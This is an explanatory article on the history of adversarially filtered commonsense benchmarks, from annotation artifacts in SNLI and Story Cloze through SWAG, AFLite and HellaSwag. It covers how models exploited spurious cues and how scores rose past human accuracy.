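# Adversarial filtering of commonsense benchmarks, from SWAG to AFLite and after

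## Why simple models could pass commonsense tests

Adversarial filtering is a technique for building benchmarks, the tests researchers use to measure AI systems. The builder trains a model on a draft of the test, finds what the model can get right from surface patterns, and replaces or removes that material. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced the technique in 2018 for tests of commonsense reasoning, meaning the everyday knowledge that lets a person say why something happened or what will probably happen next. They did so because, from 2017 on, several groups had found that crude models could score well on language tests of this kind without reading the whole question.

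### The tests and the models

In a typical item from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a set of 1,000 questions published in 2011, a man broke his toe and the test-taker must choose the more likely cause: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot. The wrong option is called the distractor. Guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 25% with four. People find the questions nearly trivial. For *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) gave 100 of them to crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), and the majority vote matched the answer key every time.

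*Adversarial testing*, a set of Stanford course slides (Potts, 2020), describes the standard way to run such a test. The builder creates a dataset by a single process and divides it into a training set and a test set. Developers work only on the training set, measure accuracy on the test set once at the end, and report the result as an estimate of how well the system generalises. The weakness is that both sets come from the same process, so any habit of the question writers appears in both, and a model that learns the habit in training gets credit for it in the test. On an out-of-distribution test, which uses questions collected in a different way, the same habit is less likely to help.

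The stronger models of the period all turned text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word or a passage. The Allen Institute for AI's ELMo (2018) gives each word an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. OpenAI's GPT (2018) learned to predict the next word of a text. Google's BERT (2018) learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and to predict whether one sentence follows another. Facebook's RoBERTa (2019) is BERT with better-tuned training and without the sentence-pair task. This general training on large amounts of text is called pretraining.

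Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task. For COPA, Kavumba and colleagues joined the premise ("the man broke his toe") to each option in turn and ran each pair through the network. They converted each pair's embedding z to a score, y = w·z + b, and fine-tuning set w, b and the network's own parameters. The model's answer is the option with the higher score, but the procedure doesn't require that score to depend on the premise.

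### Habits of the people who write the questions

The clearest evidence of such habits comes from a related task. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains about 550,000 sentence pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Given a premise and a hypothesis, a model must predict which of the three relations holds.

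Writing three sentences like this over and over is dull, and people find shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several of them from word counts. To write a true sentence, workers made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or cause that the caption left open, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To contradict a caption, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or said that the people in it were asleep. Cats also appear in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions seem to have encouraged some of these habits. Every worker saw a worked example that turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and made its neutral sentence by having puppies run to catch a stick.

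The length of a hypothesis and its word overlap with the premise also help predict the label. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Spurious cues are patterns that predict the right answer without the ability under test. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured them by dividing the number of times a word occurs under a label by its total occurrences. For the contradiction label, the ratio was 1.00 for "Nobody" (52 occurrences) and 0.88 for "sleeping" (108 occurrences). They blamed the task rather than the workers, who had no guidance or financial incentive to look for less obvious contradictions. None of the workers' sentences is wrong on its own, so the problem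 is visible only across the collection.

### Taking away half of the question

A partial-input baseline tests for cues directly. The researcher trains a model on only the part of each question that should not be enough to answer it, and compares the result with blind guessing.

Simple models can label most SNLI examples correctly without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a successor dataset with text from more genres, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% on SNLI with a small neural network that was also given only the hypothesis, and they tested the same approach on nine other inference datasets.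 It clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset.

On a dataset of statements such as "Experts were sentient", the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system given the full input. But experts are sentient and a campaign is not, which is a fact about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset. A high score on partial input shows that part of the question is often enough to predict the answer, but not whether the prediction relies on a spurious cue.

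To measure how much models that read both sentences relied on the cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the questions fastText had got right (Easy) and those it had got wrong (Hard), then ran three leading models on each part. The best scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore considerably overstated how well it did without the cues, though 72.7% is still far above chance on a three-way choice.

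The problem has persisted since 2018. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model. Hypotheses written by a language model have the problem too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI's human-written sentences scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, which apparently contain the crowd workers' patterns in a stronger form.

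### Three commonsense tests with the same fault

Story Cloze, a commonsense test from 2016, gives four sentences of a story and two possible endings. The same worker wrote both endings of a story so that personal style could not distinguish them, and nine baseline systems had scored roughly at chance. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier on the endings alone, using only their length, short runs of words and runs of four characters. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points behind the best system of the day. Their own neural language model, which also used the story, scored 67.7%.

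Each difference between the right and wrong endings is tiny. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings also had more pronouns, while wrong ones had more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues think the task itself changes how people write, and note that deceptive writing shows similar traits. That explanation is plausible but hard to test from the text alone. It is clearer that a classifier can combine many differences too small for a proofreader to notice.

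Experts also write questions that word association can settle. They wrote the 273 questions of the Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, specifically to defeat word statistics. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) checked whether word association could still settle some of the questions. They showed three annotators only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidates, and counted a question as associative when all three saw a strong link to one candidate alone. In one such question, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, a word associated with roofs rather than trees.

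The annotators found 37 such questions, 13.5% of the test. Language models scored between 73% and 92% on these and between 52% and 66% on the others. Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two names wherever the sentence would still make sense. This should reverse the correct answer without changing the difficulty, but one ensemble of ten language models fell from 58.8% to 49.6%, no better than guessing.

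The 13.5% of questions that were associative cannot alone explain how well models later did. A model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that fine-tuned models had passed 90% by 2019. Either those models had learned something real about pronouns and the world, or they were using cues too faint for three annotators to see.

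Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a claim, a reason, and two candidate assumptions, one linking the reason to the claim and the other linking it to the opposite. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined this result using two measures. The *coverage* of a cue is the share of items in which it appears in one option and not the other. Its *productivity* is the share of those items in which the option containing it is correct. With m options, a cue is useful if its productivity exceeds 1/m. The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, and there were many other cues. BERT reached 71% when given only the candidate assumptions, without the claim or the reason.

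Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of every test item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect options. BERT's best score dropped to 53%.

### Where balancing by hand runs out

Mirroring is a good repair when the format allows it. Kavumba and colleagues mirrored COPA, where RoBERTa scored 59.6% from the options alone and even the word "a" was a weak cue, by writing a new premise for each training question that made the former distractor correct. BERT trained on the original questions had scored 83.9% on test items that could be answered from the options alone and 71.9% on the others. After training on the mirrored set, it scored 74.7% and 74.4%, so it had been relying on the cues but could do most of the task without them. RoBERTa's overall score rose slightly, from 87.7% to 89.0%. It had relied on the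 cues much less than BERT, so a cue's presence in a dataset does not establish that every model's score depends on it.

But this took 500 new premises written by five fluent English speakers with a background in the field, which is a lot of skilled labour for a small dataset. The method also balances only the cues inside the options. Niven and Kao note that when they trained BERT on mirrored items as well, it rose above chance again by using word combinations that spanned the claim and the option.

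Removing known cues from Story Cloze made the test harder for a simple model, but not hard enough. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) catalogued the differences between right and wrong endings, including that "pizza" appeared more often in wrong ones. They then collected a new version under tighter rules. Workers rewrote a sensible final sentence to make it senseless, keeping its length within three words of the original, and could not simply insert "not". People still scored 100%. A classifier that saw only the endings dropped from 71.5% to 64.4%, still far above the 50% expected by chance. The endings therefore still contained cues that Sharma and colleagues had not identified.

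Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, call the older repairs "top-down" because they can remove only the biases that a researcher can recognise and write down. To avoid this limit, a "bottom-up" filter trains a model on the data and treats whatever the model can predict as suspect. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, which introduces a much larger Winograd-style dataset, give an example of a bias that a researcher's list would miss. A monkey loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting, and the model must decide what "them" refers to. No single word points to the balls, but a positive adjective goes with the thing the monkey loved. If the adjective is "dull", the answer changes to the blocks. Counting words would not reveal this pattern, but it shows up in embeddings.

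Gururangan and colleagues saw a problem with deleting examples that contain cues before anyone had built such a filter. If a builder deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion can also remove useful examples, since "animal" really does follow from "dog" and a model ought to learn that. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance cues across labels. Filters retrain after each round of changes to catch new cues as they form, but this doesn't stop them from removing useful examples.

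### Replacing answers or deleting questions

Adversarial filtering either replaces wrong answers or deletes whole questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method, which is what the name adversarial filtering (AF) originally meant. It starts with a large surplus of machine-written wrong answers for each question and repeatedly replaces those a trained model easily rejects with ones that are harder for it to reject. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced AFLite, the main algorithm for deleting questions, which drops those that simple classifiers can reliably answer from fixed embeddings.

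Replacement keeps the questions and correct answers, but it needs a source of plausible wrong answers, and generated text can contain cues of its own. Deletion works on almost any labelled dataset, including one written entirely by people, but it leaves a smaller dataset with a different mix of questions. Both methods depend on a filter model, whose correct answers determine what is removed.

A drop in the filter model's score is almost no evidence that filtering worked, because the procedure selects for questions that model gets wrong. A drop in partial-input scores is better evidence, especially for a model that was not used in the filtering, because those scores reflect the cues themselves. Human accuracy also has to hold steady. Models fail on mislabelled and ambiguous questions too, so a filter that keeps whatever the model misses can fill a test with them, lowering scores while making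 the test worse.

The most demanding check on filtering is to test models on out-of-distribution data. If filtering removed only the cues, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on questions from other sources than one trained on the original data. Le Bras and colleagues ran this comparison for AFLite. They also trained a model on a random subset of the original data, cut to the same size as the filtered set, because a smaller training set by itself changes a model's results.

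## How SWAG chose wrong answers that fool simple classifiers

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations), released in August 2018, was the first test to use adversarial filtering. Each question describes a moment in a video and asks what happens next. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The test-taker must decide whether she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll", "smiles with someone as the music plays", "is in the crowd, watching the dancers" or "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

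SWAG's correct answers come from existing video captions. Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions from two collections, one describing about 20,000 YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics and the other containing 128,000 film captions. They never used the videos. A parser split the second caption of each pair into a noun phrase ("She") and a verb phrase. The first caption and the noun phrase became the context, and the verb phrase became the correct answer. Consecutive film captions can describe events far apart in time, so the researchers left out pairs separated by more than 25 seconds.

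SWAG's correct answers are real captions that nobody wrote for a test, which removes one source of the habits that spoiled SNLI and Story Cloze. The benchmark still needed wrong answers, and any regular difference between them and the captions would be a spurious cue.

### A thousand candidates for each question

Zellers and colleagues generated the wrong answers with an LSTM language model, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained it on books and then on the video captions. To keep it from reproducing real endings, they trained five copies on different parts of the data and had each copy complete only contexts whose endings it had never seen. They collected 1,023 different endings for each context.

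SWAG avoided beam search, a standard way of finding a model's most probable sentences, because it produces unusually predictable text that a classifier can easily tell from a real caption. The resulting endings tended to use words that suited the topic but to make little physical sense. This is close to ideal for a wrong answer, as long as nothing else gives it away.

### The formal definition

Zellers and colleagues define an adversarial dataset relative to a particular kind of model. Let D be a dataset of N items, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and let f be a classifier with adjustable parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's predictions get worse. Remove item i, train f on everything else, and call the resulting parameters θᵢ. Then measure the loss on the item left out, and average over all items:

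I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f[θᵢ], (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The dataset is adversarial to f if this leave-one-out error is high, meaning that f can train on nearly all of the data and still do badly on the rest, even though both come from the same source.

The definition doesn't require the questions to be good. A dataset with random labels would satisfy it, because there would be no pattern to learn. The definition also applies only to f, not to other models.

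Maximising I directly is impractical because it would mean retraining the model once per item, and because distractors are discrete choices, which rules out gradient-based optimisation. AF approximates the maximisation in rounds.

### One round of the loop

Each context starts with nine of its 1,023 generated endings as distractors, and the others wait in a pool. A round then goes like this:

1. Divide the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a held-out part (20%).
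2. Train the filter model on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. For every held-out context, score the real ending and the nine distractors. A distractor is easy if the model scores it below the real ending.
4. Replace two easy distractors with endings from the pool that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. Start again with a new random division and a newly trained model, until the model's accuracy stops falling.

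One context reads "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar…", and its real ending is "is added to the mixing bowl". The endings in the table are real, but the scores and starting places are invented to show a round in which this context is in the held-out part.

| Ending | Before the round | Score | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | correct answer | 0.60 | correct answer |
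| is put on top of the vegetables | distractor | 0.70 | distractor |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | distractor | 0.25 | pool |
| is putting vegetable fruits | distractor | 0.05 | pool |
| is placed in the oven | pool | 0.65 | distractor |

The endings about the red sponge and the vegetable fruits both score below the real ending, so filtering removes them. It replaces them with the ending about the oven and another from the pool that the table doesn't show. The ending about sugar on top of the vegetables stays because the model scores it above the real ending. It reads like an ordinary caption, and it is wrong only because the mixer is creaming butter and there are no vegetables in the scene.

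The model scores only contexts it did not train on, because it could do well on its training data by memorizing it. Each round divides the data anew, so a given context is held out about once every five rounds. SWAG took roughly 140 rounds, so a typical context went through about 28 revisions and at most about 56 replacements. The reshuffling is meant to keep the dataset hard however a later user divides it into training and test questions.

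### Four classifiers for style

The filter model for SWAG was a combination of four small classifiers:

- A simple network received the lengths of the context and the ending, along with their perplexities. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. This network also got the probability of the final word, because some generated sentences hit a length limit and broke off.
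- A bag-of-words model averaged the embeddings of the words in the second sentence and ignored their order.
- A convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, worked on runs of two to five words.
- A small LSTM processed the second sentence with a part-of-speech tag in place of every word outside the 100 most common. It had the grammar and very little of the content.

A further network merged their outputs into a single score, and all the parts trained together.

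Zellers and colleagues deliberately chose these four weak classifiers. For example, an ending in which someone rides a horse using a hose is unlikely whatever came before. A filter that could recognise this would discard the ending as too easy, although the test ought to reward that piece of common sense. They therefore filtered only on style, not meaning. I find that hard to fault in principle, but it relied on the four classifiers catching the differences in style that a later model might detect.

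SWAG's construction hinted that removing the cues one model can detect does little to remove those that other models can detect. To save computing time, the first 100 rounds of filtering used only the network that worked from lengths and perplexities. The full combination of four classifiers still scored about 60% on the endings that defeated this network, and its accuracy fell to near chance only after the other three classifiers were added to the filtering.

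### What the human checkers removed

AF favours endings that resemble real captions, and some of those will be plausible continuations. Crowd workers therefore reviewed each context with six endings, the real one and five that had survived the filter. They marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best. They marked 33.3% of the generated endings as likely and 9.1% as gibberish, compared with 80.3% and 0.7% of the real ones.

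A question went into the dataset if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. Its distractors came from the generated endings that the worker had not marked as best or gibberish. If the worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second, Zellers and colleagues made an extra training question with the generated ending as the correct answer. These extra questions, whose endings are all generated, make up about a third of the training set (25,618 questions) and do not appear in the validation or test sets.

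The finished dataset has 113,557 questions: 73,546 for training, 20,006 for validation and 20,005 for testing. It cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question. Each question after the first 1,000 went to only one worker for checking, which kept the cost down but made the checking less thorough.

### The first results

People did well on the resulting questions. Five crowd workers answered 100 of them, and their majority vote was right 88% of the time. A single worker averaged 82.8%, and the paper's first author scored 85%. With only 100 questions, the 88% has a margin of error of about six points. The questions had also already passed a check that favoured the real ending.

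Models did much worse. FastText scored 29.0%, four points above guessing and far below its 67.0% on SNLI. But FastText works much like two of the classifiers in the filter, so its low score mostly confirms that the filtering loop worked as intended. The best system, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%. It combines ELMo's embeddings with ESIM, a network designed for SNLI that compares two sentences word by word.

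Two models that were not part of the filter still scored far above chance (25%) when given only part of the input. ESIM+ELMo scored 45.7% without the first sentence, and an LSTM with ELMo embeddings scored 42.9% from the endings alone.

Zellers and colleagues also took 100 questions that ESIM+ELMo had got wrong and asked workers why the right answer was better than the one the model had chosen. In 53.7% of the judgements, workers said the right answer suited the context better. But in 18.1% they said the wrong ending was malformed, and in another 14.4% that it was implausible regardless of context. A better model could therefore have avoided nearly a third of these mistakes without the context. The paper warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain" and suggested running AF again as models improved.

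### BERT reaches the human score

That became necessary within two months. In October 2018, *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced Google's model, reported that the larger version of BERT scored 86.3% on SWAG's test set, compared with 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT. This was above the 85% scored by SWAG's first author and within two points of the five workers' score. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning and added almost nothing specific to the task.

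Cade Metz (2018) reported in the *New York Times* article *Finally, A Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence* that BERT answered SWAG's questions as well as people did. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the newspaper that machines were still a long way from human common sense. Later models scored higher. *DeBERTa* (2020), which describes a refinement of BERT, lists validation scores of 89.9% for RoBERTa and 90.8% for DeBERTa, both above the human figure.

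### How much BERT needed the question

A high score could mean that BERT had learned a good deal about everyday events from pretraining. It could also mean that BERT was better than ELMo at detecting machine-written text. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *HellaSwag*, the paper on SWAG's successor, by removing parts of the question.

Their BERT scored 86.7% on the validation set with the full question and 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. When they kept the context but scrambled the words within each ending, it lost less than 10 points. With scrambled endings and no context, it still scored 60.4%, keeping more than half of its margin over guessing and slightly beating ESIM+ELMo's score on the intact questions.

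Trichelair and colleagues had found much the same, with BERT scoring 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. They concluded from the 10.9-point gap that BERT made some use of the context. That is fair, but the gap is a poor measure of how much BERT used it. A model may use the context on questions it could also have answered without it, and some endings are absurd enough for common sense alone to rule them out.

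Reading the endings makes the scores easier to believe. In one example on SWAG's Hugging Face page, a man rides a motorcycle into an elevator. In one wrong ending, he looks "at a mirror in the mirror", and in another he is "listening to a cup of coffee". Trichelair and colleagues also noticed repeated words and other signs of machine writing that the filter had missed.

BERT passed ESIM+ELMo's 59% accuracy after fine-tuning on just 64 questions, though it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. This speed alone doesn't show that BERT relied on surface patterns, because a model that already had the relevant knowledge would also need few examples. Together with the results on scrambled endings, however, it led Zellers and colleagues to describe BERT as a rapid learner of surface patterns in a particular dataset.

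Results on questions from another source partly support that reading. For *CODAH* (2019), people wrote questions in SWAG's format that were meant to be hard for models. After training on SWAG, BERT scored 84.2% on SWAG but only 41.3% on CODAH. Training on about 2,240 of CODAH's own questions instead raised its CODAH score to 67.5%. Some of that gain probably came from cues in CODAH's answers, since BERT scored 52.2% when it saw only the answers. SWAG still helped as training data when BERT had only a fifth of CODAH to train on, raising its score from 51.6% to 63.2%.

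### Why a stronger filter would not have been enough

For *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues tried to fix this by using BERT as the filter's classifier. They first ran the filter on YouTube captions with endings from SWAG's original LSTM. BERT's accuracy fell to about 75% and stayed there, no matter how many rounds they ran. When they gave the same filter endings written by GPT for the same captions, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Only the source of the wrong answers had changed, so the LSTM's endings had kept the accuracy from falling further.

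AF only chooses among the candidate endings it has and never edits them. Suppose the generator's text has some trait that real captions lack, such as a tendency to repeat words. If all 1,023 candidates for a context have this trait, a model that can detect it will find the right answer whichever nine the filter picks. If some candidates lack the trait, AF can select those instead, but it needs enough of them to fill all nine places.

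SWAG had both a weak filter and a weak generator. Its four classifiers missed some of the differences between the LSTM's endings and real captions, so the filtering loop left in place endings that BERT could easily recognize as machine-written. A filter as strong as BERT would have replaced some of them, but then run out of better LSTM endings. GPT's endings gave such a filter better candidates for HellaSwag. However, a generated ending can also fool the filter because it is a sensible continuation, so people still had to check HellaSwag's questions.

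## HellaSwag and the use of stronger filter models

In May 2019, seven months after BERT came close to human accuracy on SWAG, Zellers and colleagues released a successor, HellaSwag. They kept the four-option format and the filtering loop but replaced both models, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. The "Hella" stands for harder endings, longer contexts and "low-shot" activities, which have few or no examples in the training data.

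### Captions and how-to articles

About a third of HellaSwag's questions come from ActivityNet, a collection of captions for YouTube videos that had also supplied part of SWAG. The rest come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on topics from folding an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. In the WikiHow questions, the context is up to three sentences of an article, and the correct ending is the text that follows. In a question about driving, one wrong ending is an instruction to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

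HellaSwag fine-tuned GPT on text from each source and then generated endings by sampling each word according to its probability. For WikiHow, the sampling excluded the least likely words at each step (the bottom 2% of the total probability), which keeps stray words out of long endings.

HellaSwag ran its filtering rounds much as SWAG had, starting each one from a fresh copy of the pretrained BERT-Large. Sometimes the fine-tuning failed outright and left BERT at chance accuracy. HellaSwag replaced no endings in those rounds, because the predictions of a model at chance don't separate easy endings from hard ones.

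### Why the endings are two sentences long

Before settling on a format, Zellers and colleagues ran the filter on WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. BERT's accuracy started at 70% to 90% for each length, and filtering lowered it to about 35% with one sentence, 40% with two and 50% with three. Longer text gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect.

Longer endings also give people more chances to spot a wrong one. ActivityNet endings average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), and after filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, about the same as guessing, but people scored only 60%. The two-sentence WikiHow endings average 41 tokens, and on those BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. Zellers and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks zone", where the text is long enough for people to notice the nonsense but short enough that BERT mostly doesn't. The right length therefore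 depended on how well BERT could spot machine-written text, and later models were sure to be better at it.

### Rounds of human replacement

People scored only 60% on the ActivityNet questions, too low for a test of common sense, so crowd workers had to repair them. As with SWAG, each worker judged six endings, five of them machine-written. The researchers used each worker's record to estimate how often their favourite ending was correct, and combined these estimates across workers. They kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two before the next worker saw the question.

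For some contexts, workers disliked even the real ending. The final selection presumably removed most of these, since the researchers kept only the 25,000 ActivityNet questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions with the clearest human agreement. Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose to 94%. Better distractors and the removal of awkward contexts both contributed to that gain, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

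The repairs also undid part of the filtering. BERT's accuracy rose on both sources as workers removed plausible endings. On the finished ActivityNet questions, BERT-Large scored 51.7%, twice its score before the workers began, though longer fine-tuning may explain some of the difference.

### The first results

The validation and test sets have about 10,000 questions each. Half of each set covers activities or how-to categories that do not appear in the training data. To measure human accuracy, five workers answered 200 questions from each source, and their majority votes gave a weighted average of 95.6%.

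BERT-Large scored 47.3% on the HellaSwag test set, compared with 41.7% for GPT and 40.5% for the smaller BERT-Base. ESIM+ELMo, which had reached 59.2% on SWAG, scored 33.3%. BERT-Large scored 49.7% on familiar categories and 45.0% on unfamiliar ones.

One of BERT's mistakes illustrates what the filter had selected for. The context is advice on excusing unfinished homework by blaming technology. BERT assigned 61.5% confidence to a nonsensical ending full of technology words, about flying at high speed on a plane and a laptop that won't charge. It assigned 29.1% to the correct ending, which says that most teachers have had technological problems themselves.

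The filter model, BERT-Large, got the highest score, which seems odd at first. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that a dataset hard for BERT was hard for every model. But every other model they tested was weaker than BERT-Large, so the results did not show how a stronger one would do.

The HellaSwag paper also reports that BERT-Large, fine-tuned on SWAG, scored 34.6% on HellaSwag overall and 28% on its WikiHow questions. In the other direction, a model trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, a kind of text it had not seen in training. The paper concludes that SWAG required hardly any general commonsense reasoning. But the filter had picked HellaSwag's endings, and not SWAG's, to fool BERT, so BERT would do worse on HellaSwag even if it had learned equally useful things from both datasets.

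### A filter one size too small

To guess how hard HellaSwag would be for future models, Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow questions again with weaker models and tested BERT-Large on the results, without the human checks. Filtering with SWAG's old set of style classifiers barely lowered BERT-Large's score. With BERT-Base as the filter, which has a third as many parameters, BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with about 41% when BERT-Large itself was the filter.

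The researchers stressed that 63% is far from solving the task. They were right, but the 22-point gain from a single step up in model size was more worrying, because it suggested that a filtered test would become much easier as soon as a model was stronger than the filter.

That happened in July 2019, two months after HellaSwag's release, when RoBERTa scored 85.2% with the same architecture as BERT-Large.

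### The forecast of a billion GPU-hours

The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing power reaching human accuracy would take. It converted the training times of known models into hours on one graphics chip, the RTX 2080 Ti, and fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of those hours. Extending the line to human accuracy gave an estimate of a billion GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single chip, "unless algorithmic improvements are made".

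*RoBERTa* (2019) describes a pretraining run that took about a day on 1,024 V100 chips, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours. The longest run had five times as many steps, or about 125,000 GPU-hours at the same pace. A V100 is faster than an RTX 2080 Ti, but not by nearly enough to close a gap of several thousandfold. RoBERTa had already covered 78% of the distance from BERT-Large to human accuracy.

The forecast applied only if algorithms did not improve, and RoBERTa did change BERT's training recipe. But a straight line through a handful of early models was weak evidence for a forecast so far outside their range. The table gives test scores from the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept until November 2024, plus one score from *Task Compass* (2022).

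| Date | Model | Overall | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| October 2022 | CompassMTL, three models combined | 95.9% | – | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 base, ten examples | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| – | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

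CompassMTL, the first entry to pass the human score, is a relative of BERT with 567 million parameters, fine-tuned on a mixture of datasets that included HellaSwag. GPT-4's score is more impressive in one respect, because its prompt included only ten solved examples, which gave it little opportunity to learn HellaSwag's quirks.

The two right-hand columns are also relevant to the Goldilocks zone. In 2019 WikiHow was the harder source for BERT-Large. RoBERTa did 16 points better on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, and GPT-4 beat people on WikiHow but trailed them on ActivityNet. The likely reason is that a long ending gives a capable reader more chances to find a mistake, which had also made WikiHow easy for people.

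Scores have since risen. As of March 2026, LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 96.4% as the best score with ten examples. In October 2026 Cloudflare reported 99.1% for a model given each question as a choice among listed options, and in December Nace AI reported 97.6% for its Drex Max model in a similar format. However, high scores on the original questions don't guarantee high scores on altered ones. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tested 41 language models on seven kinds of variant and found them far from robust.

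### What researchers use it for in 2026

Companies still quoted HellaSwag scores in press releases for major models in July 2024, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). HellaSwag can no longer rank the best models. Most of the 2026 papers that report it test models that are small or have only been pretrained.

HellaSwag is useful for comparing pretraining data because scores start rising early in training and rise steadily. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), on cleaning web text for pretraining, lists it among the tests with the highest signal-to-noise ratio. In *UltraX* (2026), which also compares pretraining data, one model's HellaSwag score rose from 32.8% after 4 billion tokens of training to 44.6% after 20 billion, without a dip. Its score on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, rose only from 49.3% to 51.9%.

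Other researchers use HellaSwag to compare model designs. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), the best of five models scored 57.8% and the others scored between 51.4% and 53.3%, a gap too large to be noise given the standard error of half a point. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, includes HellaSwag among 50 tests of pretrained models, which scored between 67% and 81% on it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses HellaSwag to check that a small edit to a model did not harm its other abilities.

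HellaSwag is too easy to separate the strongest models and too hard to separate some small ones. The models in *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), with 51 to 355 million parameters and at most 6 billion tokens of training, score between 25% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable because the scoring methods differ. The usual method appends each ending to the context separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as the answer. The alternative shows the model all four endings together and has it pick a label. *Contextual Utility of Quantization Moves in Extreme Low-Bit LLMs* (2026) reports the two methods separately for this reason. Even within the usual method, adjusting for the length of the endings raised the score of the best model in the embedding comparison from 44.2% to 57.8%.

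### What auditors found in the questions

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had people check 300 random questions from the validation set. They counted a question as faulty if a wrong ending seemed at least as good as the official answer, or if they could rule out a wrong ending without reading the context. They found 107 faulty questions, or 36%. In one, men are playing lacrosse, and the official answer is that they "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score". The test counts "are in a field running around playing lacrosse" as wrong. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding bad data, but the fault in this example is hard to dispute.

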